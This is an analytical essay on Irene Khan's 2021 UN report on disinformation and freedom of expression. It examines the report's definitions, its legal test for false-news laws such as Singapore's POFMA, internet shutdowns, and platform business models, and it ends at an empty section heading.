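# Irene Khan's 2021 UN report on disinformation and freedom of expression

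## What the report is and how it defines disinformation

*Disinformation and freedom of opinion and expression* (UN document A/HRC/47/25, dated 13 April 2021) examines how deliberate falsehoods affect human rights and how governments and technology companies have responded. Irene Khan wrote the report as United Nations Special Rapporteur on freedom of opinion and expression. She found that disinformation does real harm and that many of the remedies were making things worse. States had passed vague laws that breach human rights law, while the large platforms concentrated on moderating posts and did not address the business model that helps falsehoods spread.

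### The mandate, the evidence and the debate

The Human Rights Council is a UN body of 47 elected member states. It appoints independent experts, many with the title of Special Rapporteur, to report on a single subject or country. According to the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, these experts are not UN staff, receive no pay from the UN and serve for at most six years. Their reports do not bind states. The treaty Khan interprets binds the states that have ratified it, but her report has legal influence only so far as her reading of that treaty persuades courts, legislators and other UN bodies.

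Khan, a lawyer from Bangladesh, ran Amnesty International from 2001 to 2009. She became Special Rapporteur in 2020, the first woman in the post, and left in August 2026 to represent Bangladesh at the UN.

For this, her first thematic report, Khan drew on submissions from 119 civil society organisations and academic bodies, but from only three international organisations, three states and three companies. She also held online consultations and met governments, social media firms and experts. The imbalance shows in the footnotes, where one organisation's submission is often the only support for a factual claim. Khan acknowledges that the size of the problem is disputed because data is lacking. She accepts the view of two university research centres that disinformation is a small part of all the information in circulation and reaches only a small proportion of people, but she holds that the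 harm is real. She leaves out campaigns that one state directs at another's population because, she says, the subject needed more consultation than her timetable allowed.

The Council debated the report on the morning of Friday 2 July 2021, according to its session schedule, *ID with SR on freedom of expression* (UN Human Rights Council, 2021). Several governments' statements are dated 1 July, as is the UN press release that Scoop (2021) republished, probably because the programme was running late. UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Starts Dialogue with the Special Rapporteur on Peaceful Assembly* (2021) reports that on 1 July the Council was still working through an earlier item and expected that it might run over into Friday. About eighty delegations and ten non-governmental organisations spoke, with a minute and a half each.

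### The legal terms

Khan's standard is article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty, together with article 19 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Article 19 protects opinion absolutely, so no state may punish people for holding an opinion or force them to hold or reveal one. Expression covers what people say, publish, seek out and receive. A state may restrict it, but only through a clear law that is necessary for, and proportionate to, one of a short list of aims, such as public health or the rights of others.

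People influence one another's opinions all the time, so influence by itself cannot violate the absolute right to hold opinions. For Khan, the critical issue is whether the person knows about the influence and consents to it.

Khan writes that people have a right to express ill-founded opinions and to indulge in parody or satire. A statement does not lose the protection of article 19 just because it is false. The definition of disinformation therefore matters, because it needs something more than falsity to distinguish disinformation from simple error.

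The Covenant places its duties on states. For companies, Khan relies on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Under these voluntary principles, a company should carry out human rights due diligence, which means continually working to find, prevent and remedy the harm its business does to rights. Speakers at a Council panel on the principles' tenth anniversary, held in the same week as the debate on Khan's report, said voluntary principles were insufficient, according to the Geneva Centre's *Highlights of Week 2* (2021). Khan is inconsistent about whether companies have a legal duty, writing that they are "expected" to respect human rights in paragraph 63 but "obliged" to do so under international law in paragraph 95.

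### One false polling date under five definitions

Khan begins by acknowledging that there is no agreed definition of disinformation, and she compares four approaches before choosing her own. The European Commission wrote its definition for a 2018 code of practice. The Broadband Commission for Sustainable Development used a broader definition in a 2020 study published by the UN's telecommunication and cultural agencies. *Information disorder* (Wardle and Derakhshan, 2017), a study for the Council of Europe, distinguished disinformation from misinformation, which is false but not meant to harm, and from malinformation, which is genuine information spread to cause harm. Camille François's *Actors, Behaviors, Content* (2019) divided "viral deception" into manipulative actors, deceptive behaviour and harmful content.

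| Approach | Content | Purpose or conduct | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Verifiably false or misleading | To deceive the public or make money | Possible public harm |
| Broadband Commission | False or misleading | Irrelevant | Potential consequences |
| Wardle and Derakhshan | False | To cause harm | Any intended harm |
| François | Harmful, whether or not false | Manipulative actor, deceptive behaviour | Part of the content element |
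| Khan | False | To cause harm | Serious social harm |

In a hypothetical example, a campaign worker posts that a town's Thursday vote has moved to Friday, hoping the other side's supporters will turn up a day late. A neighbour believes the post and forwards it to a family chat to be helpful.

Nearly everyone would call the campaign worker's post disinformation, because the date can be checked, the worker knows it is wrong, and the purpose is to keep people from voting. The definitions give different results for the forwarded message. Under the Broadband Commission's approach, it is still disinformation, since the family may lose its votes whatever the neighbour meant. Under Wardle and Derakhshan's, it becomes misinformation when the neighbour forwards it. The European Commission's wording is harder to apply, because it describes information created, presented and spread to deceive or to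 profit, and it is unclear whose purpose counts once the neighbour forwards the message. The message is still disinformation if the author's purpose counts, but not if the neighbour's does.

Under François's approach, an investigator would instead start by finding out who runs the account and whether it is one of two hundred fake accounts pushing the same message. The wrong date might hardly matter. Facebook draws on this approach in its policy against "coordinated inauthentic behaviour". The approach is attractive because nobody has to rule on truth. According to Democracy Digest's *A Disinformation ABC*, the working group that released François's paper wanted policymakers to concentrate on actors and behaviour because much false content may be protected speech. However, a campaign worker who posts the false date once, under their own name, may leave no suspicious pattern of behaviour, and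 an investigator could then identify the post only by its content.

In paragraph 15, Khan defines disinformation as "false information that is disseminated intentionally to cause serious social harm". When people spread a falsehood without realising that it is one, she calls it misinformation. Suppose a campaign worker posts a made-up election date to keep people in one town from voting, and a neighbour passes it on, believing it. The neighbour's message is misinformation. The campaign worker's post is disinformation if lost votes in one town count as serious social harm, but Khan doesn't say how serious the harm must be. Her definition is close to Wardle and Derakhshan's but sets a higher bar for harm. It is good for free expression because it distinguishes people who make honest mistakes from people who lie deliberately.

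If the owner of a junk news site publishes the false polling date because election scares bring in advertising money, and does not care who votes, the European Commission's definition covers the case because it includes economic gain. Khan's seems not to. The owner is not aiming at social harm, so this is not disinformation, and knows that the date is wrong, so it is not misinformation either. The omission matters because two paragraphs later Khan describes disinformation as a lucrative global business, and even as a way of "making money by purposefully spreading lies". Her definition could cover the owner if knowing that harm will follow counts as intending it, but she does not argue this. The *Joint Statement on the Impact of Disinformation on Human Rights* (DFAT, Australia's foreign ministry, 2021), which Ukraine and other states made for the Council debate, covers such cases by defining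 disinformation as falsehood intended to deceive, whether to cause harm or for personal, political or financial gain.

### Whether the definition holds

The definition of disinformation that Khan adopts in paragraph 15 depends on distinguishing fact from falsehood and on whether there is an intent to harm. But in paragraph 10 she writes of "the impossibility of drawing clear lines between fact and falsehood", and she thinks it is also impossible to draw a clear line between having and not having an intent to harm.

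The two passages are compatible up to a point, because a concept with unclear limits can still cover clear cases, such as a claim about a polling date. Khan also offers the definition only as a tool of analysis for her report, and never proposes it as the wording of a criminal offence. But the hard cases she lists are satire, opinion, belief and uncertain knowledge, where careless use of the word "disinformation" does the most damage. Much of what people said about COVID-19 in early 2020 was uncertain knowledge. A definition that settles only cases as clear as a polling date gives legislators and moderators little help in deciding what to leave alone. The Czech Republic's *47th Session of the Human Rights Council* (2021) is more favourable, and calls the report a very useful theoretical foundation for future work.

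When Khan presented the report to the Council, she widened the definition. UN Geneva's *Access to Reliable Information Sources is the Obvious Antidote to Disinformation* summarises her speech as defining disinformation as "false or misleading information", which can include true statements. If the campaign worker writes only that the next district votes on Friday, which is correct, but posts it where local voters are likely to misread it, the post is disinformation under the spoken definition but not under paragraph 15. Applying the spoken definition therefore requires someone to judge what impression a true statement leaves. Khan had reason to be wary of the phrase, since in the report she criticises a Singaporean statute as circular for defining a false statement as one that is "false or misleading".

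The distinction between disinformation and misinformation matters little later in the report. Khan promises not to use the terms interchangeably, but four of her recommendations to companies, including the one on content policies, name both and ask for the same measures on each. For states, she drops the requirement of intent to harm and says they should not spread statements that they "know or should reasonably know to be false". A health ministry that carelessly published false infection figures would break that rule, but its mistake would not meet the definition of disinformation in paragraph 15. The stricter standard seems right for a body with a ministry's reach and means of checking, but it means that the formal definition governs less of the report than its prominent place suggests.

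Disagreement within the UN continued after Khan's report. In the United Nations' *Countering disinformation for the promotion and protection of human rights* (2022), the Secretary-General wrote that the term still had no clear definition. He called Khan's definition and the Broadband Commission's similar, although hers requires intent and the Commission's applies regardless of intent.

### Cause or consequence

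Khan's most disputable claim, stated without qualification in paragraph 21, is that disinformation is "not the cause but the consequence of societal crises" and of the breakdown of public trust in institutions. She argues that technology and malicious actors alone cannot explain its growth. She also points to news organisations struggling against online platforms, governments that make too little information public, low media literacy, and decades of economic deprivation and political exclusion that have left some people easier to manipulate. If she is right, a strategy that targets false posts and ignores the grievances behind them is unlikely to work.

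She gives little evidence for this. For the grievances she cites submissions from two organisations, the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 and the Internet Governance Project, and for the flat statement she cites nothing. The Wardle and Derakhshan study, which she uses only for its definitions, offers better support. The Council of Europe's *Information Disorder*, a page about that study, says disinformation campaigns grow much faster among marginalised communities that already mistrust mainstream media. Yet in the study's executive summary, First Draft's *Council of Europe Report*, Wardle and Derakhshan worry most about the long-term effect of campaigns designed specifically to "sow mistrust and confusion", which would make mistrust a result of disinformation.

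Khan treats lost trust as both a cause and a result of disinformation. She writes in paragraph 2 that disinformation destroys people's trust in governments and institutions, and in paragraph 84 she says much the same of democratic institutions. Delegations that welcomed her report also treated disinformation as a cause of mistrust. Sweden, speaking for eight Nordic and Baltic countries, said that disinformation was contributing to public mistrust, and Ireland's *Interactive dialogue with the Special Rapporteur* (2021) describes it as eroding trust in institutions. A year later, Michelle Bachelet, then the UN's human rights chief, agreed with paragraph 21, which treats lost trust as a cause. She called disinformation a symptom of inequality and lost trust, though she added that governments can fuel it, according to Global Issues' *Rise of disinformation a symptom of ‘global diseases’ undermining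 public trust* (2022).

Most plausibly, distrust makes people receptive to falsehoods, and the falsehoods deepen the distrust. Khan comes close to this account when she writes of disinformation "interacting" with grievances, but paragraph 21 does not describe a loop. The difference matters in practice because a loop would make it worth acting on the falsehoods as well as the grievances.

According to UN Geneva, some speakers in the Council rejected the claim that disinformation resulted from societal breakdown, saying it was an explicit goal of some governments. The best evidence for this objection is in Khan's chapter on states. In Myanmar, a military outfit called the "Tatmadaw true news information team" posted doctored and mislabelled photographs about the Rohingya crisis until Facebook blocked its accounts in August 2018 for spreading hate speech. In the Philippines, state agents falsely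 brand activists, journalists and political opponents as communists or terrorists, a practice known as "red-tagging" that puts them at greater risk of being arrested, attacked or killed. Khan adds that state actors in various countries denied the spread of COVID-19 or gave out false infection and death figures. She argues that when a state promotes its own false account and systematically suppresses other sources, it denies people their right under article 19 to seek and receive information.

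The photographs and the red-tagging are hard to see as consequences of lost trust, because people with power produced these falsehoods for their own purposes. Paragraph 21 can explain why audiences believe such falsehoods. A town that already expects its election officials to be erratic will believe in a sudden change of date more readily than a town that trusts them, but this distrust does not explain why the campaign worker wrote the post. Khan does not separate the question of why people believe disinformation from the question of why others produce it. Leaving out cross-border campaigns makes the two easier to confuse, since those are the cases in which the source is most plainly a government with a plan. The Ukraine-led group put such operations near the centre of its statement. In her 2025 report to the UN Human Rights Council, Khan addressed both questions, describing manipulation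 that states and populist politicians instigate and that exploits people's grievances.

Governments can also make use of accusations of disinformation. Some speakers in the 2021 debate said that certain countries fabricate disinformation as a human rights pretext for meddling in other countries' affairs, and that some Special Rapporteurs repeat it uncritically. Some said that Khan's report contained falsehoods and that their countries had the right to make their own laws. By contrast, ARTICLE 19 (2021), speaking for eleven non-governmental organisations, complained that many states were using disinformation as a pretext to crack down on public debate and journalists' work.

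## How the report judges state laws against false news

Khan judges every state measure against disinformation by the three conditions in article 19 (3) of the Covenant. A government must meet all three, and proving that a statement was false does not satisfy any of them.

### The three-part test

The first condition is that the law must be clear. People must be able to find it and work out what it forbids. Khan adds that vague laws fail this condition because they let officials decide cases arbitrarily. An offence of publishing "biased" news, with no definition of bias, would fail whatever its purpose.

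The law must also serve a legitimate aim. The Covenant lists the rights and reputations of others, national security, public order, and public health or morals, but not truth. Khan concludes in paragraph 40 that prohibiting false information is "not in itself a legitimate aim", so a state has to show a close and concrete connection between the falsehood and one of the listed interests. A law could prohibit the false claim that a poisonous chemical cures COVID-19, because people who believe it may drink the chemical, but not the false claim that NASA faked the moon landings, however many people believed it.

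The last condition is that the restriction be necessary and proportionate. Khan considers how directly the speech causes the harm, how severe the harm is and how soon it will follow. The state must choose the least restrictive measure that would work, so it may not delete a post if a correction would be enough. Speech about politics and public affairs has especially strong protection, so a state must meet a higher threshold at every step to restrict it.

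In paragraph 41, Khan calls criminal penalties disproportionate in all but the most egregious cases, and in paragraph 89 she limits them to the worst incitement to violence, hatred or discrimination. She refers to the Rabat Plan of Action, guidance from a series of UN expert workshops, for judging how serious incitement is. Its six factors are the context, the speaker's status, the speaker's intent, the content and form of the speech, its reach, and the likelihood of harm. If a militia leader tells 100,000 followers, during a week of riots, that a religious minority has poisoned the town's wells and must be punished for it tonight, every factor favours prosecution. If a teenager repeats the rumour to six friends in a quiet town, the claim is just as false, but almost every factor weighs against prosecution.

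Read literally, the limit in paragraph 89 is too broad because it would rule out prosecuting financial fraud, even though Khan describes fraud laws in paragraph 52 as a long-established response to harmful falsehoods. She presumably means the limit to apply to falsehoods about public affairs.

### A ban that Khan accepts

In paragraph 42, Khan writes that electoral laws may forbid falsehoods about electoral integrity, provided that the ban is narrow, time-limited and tailored to avoid restricting political debate. The easiest case is a campaign worker who posts that a town's Thursday vote has moved to Friday. A law could forbid knowingly false statements about when, where and how to vote during the month before polling day. Officials would have little to interpret. The law would aim to protect other people's right to vote, the harm would follow directly from the post, and nobody could repair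 it after the polls closed. Three weeks before the vote, a correction might be enough, but the night before, a court could reasonably order the post removed.

"Electoral integrity" can cover much more than polling dates. Khan's examples of election disinformation include Donald Trump's baseless claims of fraud in 2020, and she does not say whether a permissible ban could cover such claims. It probably shouldn't, because a ban on alleging fraud would also apply to people who had seen real fraud but could not yet prove it, and it would be most useful to governments that rig elections. Enforcement is also unclear, because paragraph 89 would exclude criminal penalties unless the falsehood amounted to incitement, leaving only civil fines and court orders.

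### Singapore's law

Singapore's Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act (POFMA) lets ministers order people who post a false statement of fact to put up a correction notice. Khan calls the law's definition of falsehood circular, and she names Singapore and Malaysia as countries that have given the executive "unfettered discretion" without judicial oversight.

Under Section 2 (2) (b) of the *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act 2019* (Singapore Statutes Online, 2019), a statement is "false if it is false or misleading", in whole or in part, alone or in context. The definition is circular, but the word "misleading" matters more because it can cover literally true statements, as it does in the definition Khan gave the Council. In *Singapore's reply to the Special Rapporteur* (Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2019), a letter to Khan's predecessor, David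 Kaye, Singapore's ambassador defended the definition, writing that it came from existing case law, under which a statement can be false because of what it leaves out.

The courts have since interpreted the definition broadly. The opposition Singapore Democratic Party wrote of a "rising proportion" of Singaporean professionals and managers losing their jobs. The minister took this as a claim that the number was rising, and in October 2021 the Court of Appeal upheld the correction orders against that claim. According to *Deconstructing the legal contours of POFMA*, a Singapore Courts brief on the case, a minister may act if one of several reasonable readings of a post is false, whatever the writer meant or believed. The court cancelled part of one order because the party's readers would not have understood the word "local" as the minister did. But the first condition of Khan's test is that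 people can know in advance what a law forbids, which is hard when writers must allow for every reasonable reading of a sentence.

Khan was wrong about judicial oversight. The Permanent Mission of Singapore (2021) told the Council that the Act has four separate provisions for appeals to the courts, that judges were already hearing cases under it, and that she had failed to check basic facts. Her footnote cites Kaye's letter criticising the bill but not Singapore's reply that a court could hear a case as early as nine days after someone first challenged an order. Singapore's judges have also insisted that the final decision is theirs. Mothership (2021), a Singapore news site, reported that Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon called it "untenable" to treat a statement as false just because a minister has identified it as such.

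Khan's complaint about wide discretion still holds, because the courts do not review everything that the three-part test covers. Section 4 treats preventing "a diminution of public confidence" in the government as being in the public interest, so a minister may act against a falsehood because it makes the government look bad. Article 19 does not list this aim, although the Court of Appeal held that lost trust in public institutions can threaten public order. In a statutory appeal, judges decide whether the statement was false, but only the minister decides whether an order serves the public interest. Judicial review covers illegality, irrationality and procedural impropriety, and none of these grounds requires the minister to show that a milder measure would have failed. The speaker also bears the burden of proof, and must raise a reasonable suspicion that the order was wrong before the minister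 has to defend it.

A more basic disagreement is whether falsehoods deserve protection. Singapore's Court of Appeal held that the country's constitution protects a statement only until a judge finds it false, whereas article 19 of the Covenant protects expression whether or not it is true. Singapore has not ratified the Covenant, as the civil society alliance CIVICUS points out, so article 19 (3) does not bind it.

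Singapore's best argument is that its correction orders are proportionate. Its delegation said that they "do not silence anyone", since the original post stays up and readers can compare it with the official version. The government's record, *POFMA Action Taken Up To 1 Jul 2026* (POFMA Office, 2026), largely supports this. It lists 92 cases and 146 correction directions, but no directions ordering a speaker to stop communicating a statement or a platform to disable access to one. Khan's own standard is the least restrictive means, and a correction notice is far less restrictive than a prison sentence, but she does not consider the difference.

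The same record includes harsher orders by ministers. Five orders, two of which no longer apply, blocked access to online locations, and three disabled sites that the government had formally declared to be repeat sources of falsehoods. The government has declared 27 such locations in all. A declared site must warn its visitors and give up paid content, or risk losing its audience in Singapore.

The totals also don't show who receives the orders. CIVICUS accuses the government of using POFMA to target and silence activists, journalists and opposition politicians. During the 2020 election campaign, the Singapore Democratic Party had to attach a correction to a Facebook post about a supposed plan for a population of 10 million. The Court of Appeal refused it permission to appeal in 2022, according to Legal Wires. The party caused part of the delay. According to the Singapore High Court (2022),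 it received the order on 4 July but didn't ask the minister to cancel it until 17 August. But even a prompt challenge may come too late in an election campaign, after voters have seen the government's correction on its opponent's post.

Singapore's delegation ended by telling the Council that "our laws are ours to make", and other governments said much the same in the 2021 debate. This is a poor answer for states that have ratified the Covenant, because they agreed to limits on their laws. The argument has more force for Singapore, which has not ratified the Covenant, but it doesn't show that a minister should decide what is false.

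### Shutdowns and orders to platforms

Belarus, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ethiopia and Myanmar all cut off the internet around elections in the two years before Khan's report, ostensibly to stop disinformation that could incite violence. Khan calls shutdowns inherently disproportionate because they block every use of the internet to stop one. Shutdowns also seem likely to fail to stop disinformation. An election commission cannot correct a false polling date online for voters who have no connection, and Khan expects rumours to spread when people lose their other sources. An Indonesian court similarly ruled in 2020 that a shutdown in Papua and West Papua was excessive and unnecessary.

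A government might defend a blackout of a few hours in one riot-torn district as a limited measure, but Khan's objection is stronger, because even a short blackout cuts off everyone in the district when they most need news of where the violence is. The Council resolution that Khan cites left some room for the government's argument, since it condemned shutdowns that "intentionally and arbitrarily" disrupt access. Most shutdowns are also short. Internet Society Pulse's *Tracking Internet Shutdown, 2019–2025* counts 916 in 61 countries, nearly half of them in India, and about 71 per cent lasted no more than a day.

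Governments have continued to shut down the internet. *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026), written for the campaign group Access Now and its coalition, records 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. Of the 313, 75 continued into 2026, according to The Wire's *India, Asia-Pacific and the Surge of Internet Shutdowns in 2025* (2026). Access Now's total for one year is a third of Pulse's for seven, so the totals depend heavily on how shutdowns are counted, and the trend within a single count is more reliable. Neither total separates out the shutdowns that governments justified by citing disinformation.

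Other governments leave the network running but make platforms remove posts. Khan criticises laws in Kenya, Pakistan and Russia that let the authorities order the removal of whatever they consider illegal, including "fake news", with little or no due process. Platforms that do not comply face large fines or blocking. Under Germany's Network Enforcement Act, the company itself must judge posts that users flag as breaking certain provisions of the criminal code, and remove the illegal ones within a short time or face heavy fines. Khan argues that companies will remove too much, since a fine would hurt them more than wrongly deleting a post. The prediction is reasonable, but she gives no removal figures to support it. She worries more that other governments have cited the German law, which does not prohibit disinformation, to justify laws that do and that allow "fake news" to be removed without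 a court order.

Singapore's ambassador drew attention to this difference in 2019. Under POFMA the minister identifies the falsehood, so platforms do not have to guess or delete lawful posts to be safe. This addresses over-removal by giving the decision to a politician. Khan wants courts to decide, which takes time, and Singapore says it must be able to "break virality in a matter of hours". The two positions are closer than they look, because Khan objects to removal without "a judicial or even a quasi-judicial order", which suggests that she might accept a specialist tribunal able to rule overnight on a false polling date.

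Some governments want to force platforms to keep posts up. After the large platforms suspended Trump in January 2021, Poland proposed making them restore any post that a largely government-controlled body considered lawful, and a Brazilian proposal would have penalised companies for removing posts because of their viewpoint. The three-part test is hard to apply to these "must-carry" laws, because a law that keeps a post online does not silence the person who wrote it. Khan instead objects that such laws could be harmful if they conflict with the prohibition of hate speech in international law. Texas later passed such a law. In 2024 the US Supreme Court set aside a lower court's ruling on it and sent the case back without deciding whether the law was constitutional, according to *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra, 2026), a worldwide survey of rules on false information.

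### Prosecutions and the growth of false-news laws

At least 17 states passed laws against false or problematic information about the pandemic in the year before Khan's report. She also cites the Committee to Protect Journalists, a press-freedom group, which counted at least 34 journalists jailed on "fake news" charges in 2020, up from one in 2012. Egyptian authorities prosecuted journalists and human rights defenders for "false news" after they published reports on human rights in the country. Her Turkish example is weaker because the provisions she quotes are not false-news laws. They punish people who "denigrate the Turkish nation" or "insult the President", so they show the danger of vague speech offences in general.

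The number of rules has grown quickly since then. Abbas and colleagues coded 409 instruments from 1995 to 2025, with 11 from 2016, 46 from 2023, 67 from 2024 and 71 from 2025. Of the 409, 242 allow imprisonment and 104 let an official body decide what is true. By the end of 2025, 69 applied even to people who share false information carelessly or by mistake.

These totals are not comparable with Khan's 17. Only 271 of the instruments are binding law, and the rest are mostly drafts, voluntary codes and policy reports. Many also deal with subjects other than false news as Khan uses the term, and half of those from 2023 to 2025 have provisions on child safety. The 71 instruments from 2025 therefore cannot be counted as 71 new false-news laws. More laws with prison terms also do not necessarily mean more prisoners. Abbas and colleagues found that comparable enforcement data is unavailable for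 many jurisdictions, so their counts cannot be used to extend Khan's figure for jailed journalists beyond 2020.

All three researchers work at the National University of Singapore, and Singapore's education ministry funds the project, which is a reason to read their account of POFMA with care. They nevertheless classify the law as "truth-policing" and report concerns about its repeated use against a small number of people, though they say they cannot tell from the evidence whether this reflects selective enforcement or repeated breaches.

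Their findings also suggest that Singapore's arrangement is common. Where a law lets officials decide what is true, a minister or agency usually decides first and a court reviews the decision on appeal. About 70 per cent of such laws expressly provide for an appeal or judicial review, so the complaint that they lack judicial oversight would be wrong for most of them. Brazil is closer to Khan's recommendation because it gives its Electoral Court power over false electoral information.

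Newer laws more often put duties on platforms or target a specific harm, such as sexual deepfakes. This is an improvement under Khan's test because a named harm is easier to connect to a legitimate aim. But governments have mostly added these laws to the old ones. Of the 34 measures that have ended through repeal, withdrawal, replacement or a court ruling, 16 were temporary pandemic rules.

### What courts and the Council have done

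Khan cites the first four of these rulings, and Abbas and colleagues report the last three.

| Year | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Supreme Court of Zimbabwe | Struck down a false-news offence |
| 2004 | Supreme Court of Uganda | Struck down a false-news offence |
| 2014 | High Court of Zambia | Struck down a false-news offence |
| 2018 | West Africa's regional court | Ordered the Gambia to repeal its sedition, false-news and criminal defamation offences |
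| 2024 | Bombay High Court | Struck down rules for an official unit to identify false information about India's government |
| 2025 | Constitutional Court of Mongolia | Struck down a criminal false-information provision |
| 2026 | Constitutional Court of Uganda | Annulled a 2022 law that criminalised spreading false information |

Khan dates the Gambian ruling to 2016, but the judgment number in her footnote ends in "04/18".

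These decisions show that judges in quite different legal systems have found such laws too broad or too vague. The Indian and Mongolian courts were both concerned about the breadth or clarity of the provisions and about the safeguards on the state's power to decide what is true. The list is a selection, however, and Singapore's Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion six months after Khan's report appeared. Abbas and colleagues consider the recent cases too few to establish a general pattern.

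A single court ruling against a false-news offence may settle little, as Uganda shows. Its Supreme Court struck down the old offence in 2004, but Parliament passed a new one in 2022. The Constitutional Court annulled the new law in March 2026 because Parliament had not ensured it had a quorum, so Parliament remains free to pass the law again with one.

The Human Rights Council has moved part of the way towards Khan's position. On 6 July 2026 it unanimously adopted a resolution on freedom of expression presented by Canada and a core group of states, as the EU's diplomatic service reports in *HRC62* (EEAS). The resolution condemns internet shutdowns and the misuse of misinformation laws to suppress legitimate expression. It also calls on governments not to imprison or fine people for media offences where the penalty is disproportionate, according to *Landmark UN Human Rights Council Resolution*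 (Media Rights Agenda, 2026), by a Nigerian press-freedom group. A second resolution of the same day calls on states to keep their responses to disinformation within human rights law, the group reports in *UN Human Rights Council Urges Governments to Respect, Protect Freedom of Expression* (2026).

Khan wanted states to repeal criminal libel altogether, but the Council only encourages them to review and repeal criminal defamation laws where they serve to silence journalists. The Council's wording on prison also falls short of what she asked for, because a government that jails a reporter for false news can still maintain that the sentence was proportionate.

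## How the report says platforms spread and police falsehood

Khan focuses mostly on Facebook, YouTube and Twitter (now X) because information about other companies was hard to find. In paragraph 65 she calls their moderation measures "generally positive", but she thinks the measures cannot make a meaningful difference without a serious review of the advertising-driven business model.

### How the business model spreads falsehoods

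A platform funded by advertising earns more when people stay longer. Suppose a woman with a bad back watches a video about a herbal remedy to the end. The platform records this, along with her searches and the posts she lingers over, and uses the record to predict what will keep her watching. Its ranking system then puts similar videos at the top of her feed, including one that falsely claims the herb cures cancer. When she and others watch that video and argue about it in the comments, the system predicts that more people will do the same and shows it to them too. This amplification gives the video far more reach than its maker's followers could. The platform also sells advertisers space beside the videos and access to people with bad backs.

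A platform can spread a falsehood without anyone there wanting users to believe it, because its system promotes whatever holds attention. Khan argues that sensational content often does, but she offers no measurements. *Disinformation, Stochastic Harm, and Costly Effort* (Shehroze Khan and Wright, 2022) cites a study of Twitter in which false stories travelled faster and farther than true ones, though that study did not isolate the effect of ranking.

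People who publish falsehoods may also earn money from advertising. Irene Khan writes that technology companies are "purportedly" letting junk news sites run advertisements beside COVID-19 conspiracy theories. Advertising can therefore fund both the creation of a falsehood and its distribution.

Moderation usually starts after a post has begun to spread. Deleting the cancer video after a million people have watched it does not undo that exposure, and the ranking system can still promote the next one. A Harvard team, Donovan, Dreyfuss and colleagues (2021), told Khan in *Submission to the UN Special Rapporteur* that moderation is "reactive and therefore insufficient". They also argued that the right to express oneself does not include a right to have disinformation amplified at scale. On that view, a platform could stop recommending the video without deleting it.

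Platforms also have little incentive to moderate well. They pay for the staff and software and lose advertising income when they limit a popular post, while other people bear most of the harm. Shehroze Khan and Wright model a regulator that fines a platform for moderating less than a set standard requires. If the standard is fixed, no fine is large enough to work, because people who spread disinformation learn to get round the rule and the platform can comply while doing less and less. A standard that tightens after each harmful event can work, but only if the regulator overreacts by demanding more effort than would otherwise be ideal. The model supports Irene Khan's doubts about moderation, but it assumes that limiting disinformation reduces engagement on a platform.

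### Whether hidden curation violates freedom of opinion

Khan's boldest legal argument, in paragraphs 33 to 36, is that some of this ranking and targeting violates freedom of opinion. The right covers forming an opinion by one's own reasoning as well as holding one. A standard commentary on the Covenant gives brainwashing and psychoactive drugs as examples of violations. Khan adds a digital equivalent, influencing people's thoughts without their knowledge or consent, and gives platforms' recommendation systems and microtargeting as examples. Microtargeting means collecting information about people and using it to show them tailored political advertisements (Ó Fathaigh, Dobber and colleagues, 2021, *Microtargeted propaganda by foreign actors*).

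Much of the argument comes from *Losing the Freedom to Be Human* (2020) by the American law professor Evelyn Aswad. She finds three protections in the treaty's promise of opinion "without interference". People need not reveal their opinions, which matters when Amazon records what a reader highlights on a Kindle. Nobody may manipulate how they form opinions, as she worries recommendation systems and targeted messages may do. Nobody may penalise them for their opinions, as companies could do by using personal data to treat customers differently according to their political or religious views.

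The treaty's history gives Khan some support for applying the right to companies. In 1950 the United States and the United Kingdom wanted article 19 to cover only interference by governments. They lost the vote eight to five, with one abstention. Aswad concludes that states should regulate private interference too.

Khan goes further than Aswad, her source. Aswad accepts that all advertising and advocacy interferes with opinions in some sense, and would count influence as a violation of the right only if it is deliberate, non-consensual, and overwhelms a person's will or manipulates their reasoning. She introduces this test with "it may be that", which Khan leaves out when quoting the sentence. Aswad states the test more firmly later in the article, but on whether platforms fail it, she writes only that their methods raise "sobering questions". Khan writes in paragraph 36 that such techniques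 "contravene" the right, but in paragraph 66 that data collection and targeted advertising "may violate" it. The more cautious wording of paragraph 66 fits her sources better.

The difference matters because the right to hold opinions is absolute. A state can justify limiting expression to protect public health, but nobody can justify interfering with opinion on that ground. Suppose that, in a pandemic, a platform works out which users distrust vaccines and puts the health ministry's advice at the top of their feeds. It is influencing their opinions without their knowledge, just as it would be if it promoted a false cure. Khan approves in general of efforts to promote authoritative content, but if hidden curation is enough to violate the right, the platform's good purpose does not excuse it.

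Whether a platform violates the right therefore depends on Khan's test of knowledge and consent. She bases the test on a point in Kate Jones's *Online Disinformation and Political Discourse* (Chatham House, 2019), that being open to many influences is part of a person's autonomy. If accepting a page of terms and conditions counts as consent, almost no platform violates the right. Aswad asks for much more: consent that is free, informed and given before any data is collected. She questions whether people can consent freely to products designed to be addictive, or to services they cannot do without. She notes that when Californians ask for their data to be deleted, some companies close their accounts. By her standard of consent alone, nearly every personalised feed, even one that shows a football fan more football, would violate an absolute right.

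Aswad's threshold avoids this problem, and Khan would have done better to keep it. Ó Fathaigh and colleagues similarly adopt a definition of manipulation as "the covert subversion of another person's decision-making power". A campaign that identifies anxious voters, sends each one the false story most likely to frighten them and conceals why they received it is a much stronger case of manipulation than the football fan's feed, which doesn't subvert anyone's decisions.

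Campaign groups have defended Khan's reading. Liberties' *Informing the Disinfo Debate* also argues that surveillance-based advertising and recommendation systems severely affect the absolute freedom to form an opinion. Privacy International's *The UN Report on Disinformation* welcomes the argument but uses the weaker phrase "may amount to an interference". Susie Alegre, a lawyer whose work Khan cites, told The Freethinker (2024) that a UN committee had addressed children's freedom of thought and algorithmic profiling in 2021, which she believed was a first in international jurisprudence.

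The main reason for doubt is that courts have hardly dealt with the question. Chatham House's *Mental Autonomy Must be Preserved as Tech Advances* (2020) found little case law outside religion and conscience, and called for more work on distinguishing persuasion from manipulation. The argument is also harder to make in Europe because, as Aswad notes, the European Convention on Human Rights treats holding opinions as part of freedom of expression, which states may limit. *Online Disinformation, Microtargeting, and Freedom of Expression* (2025) stresses that the Convention's article on expression can do little to regulate disinformation, and asks whether to move beyond human rights law.

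### What experiments on feeds have found

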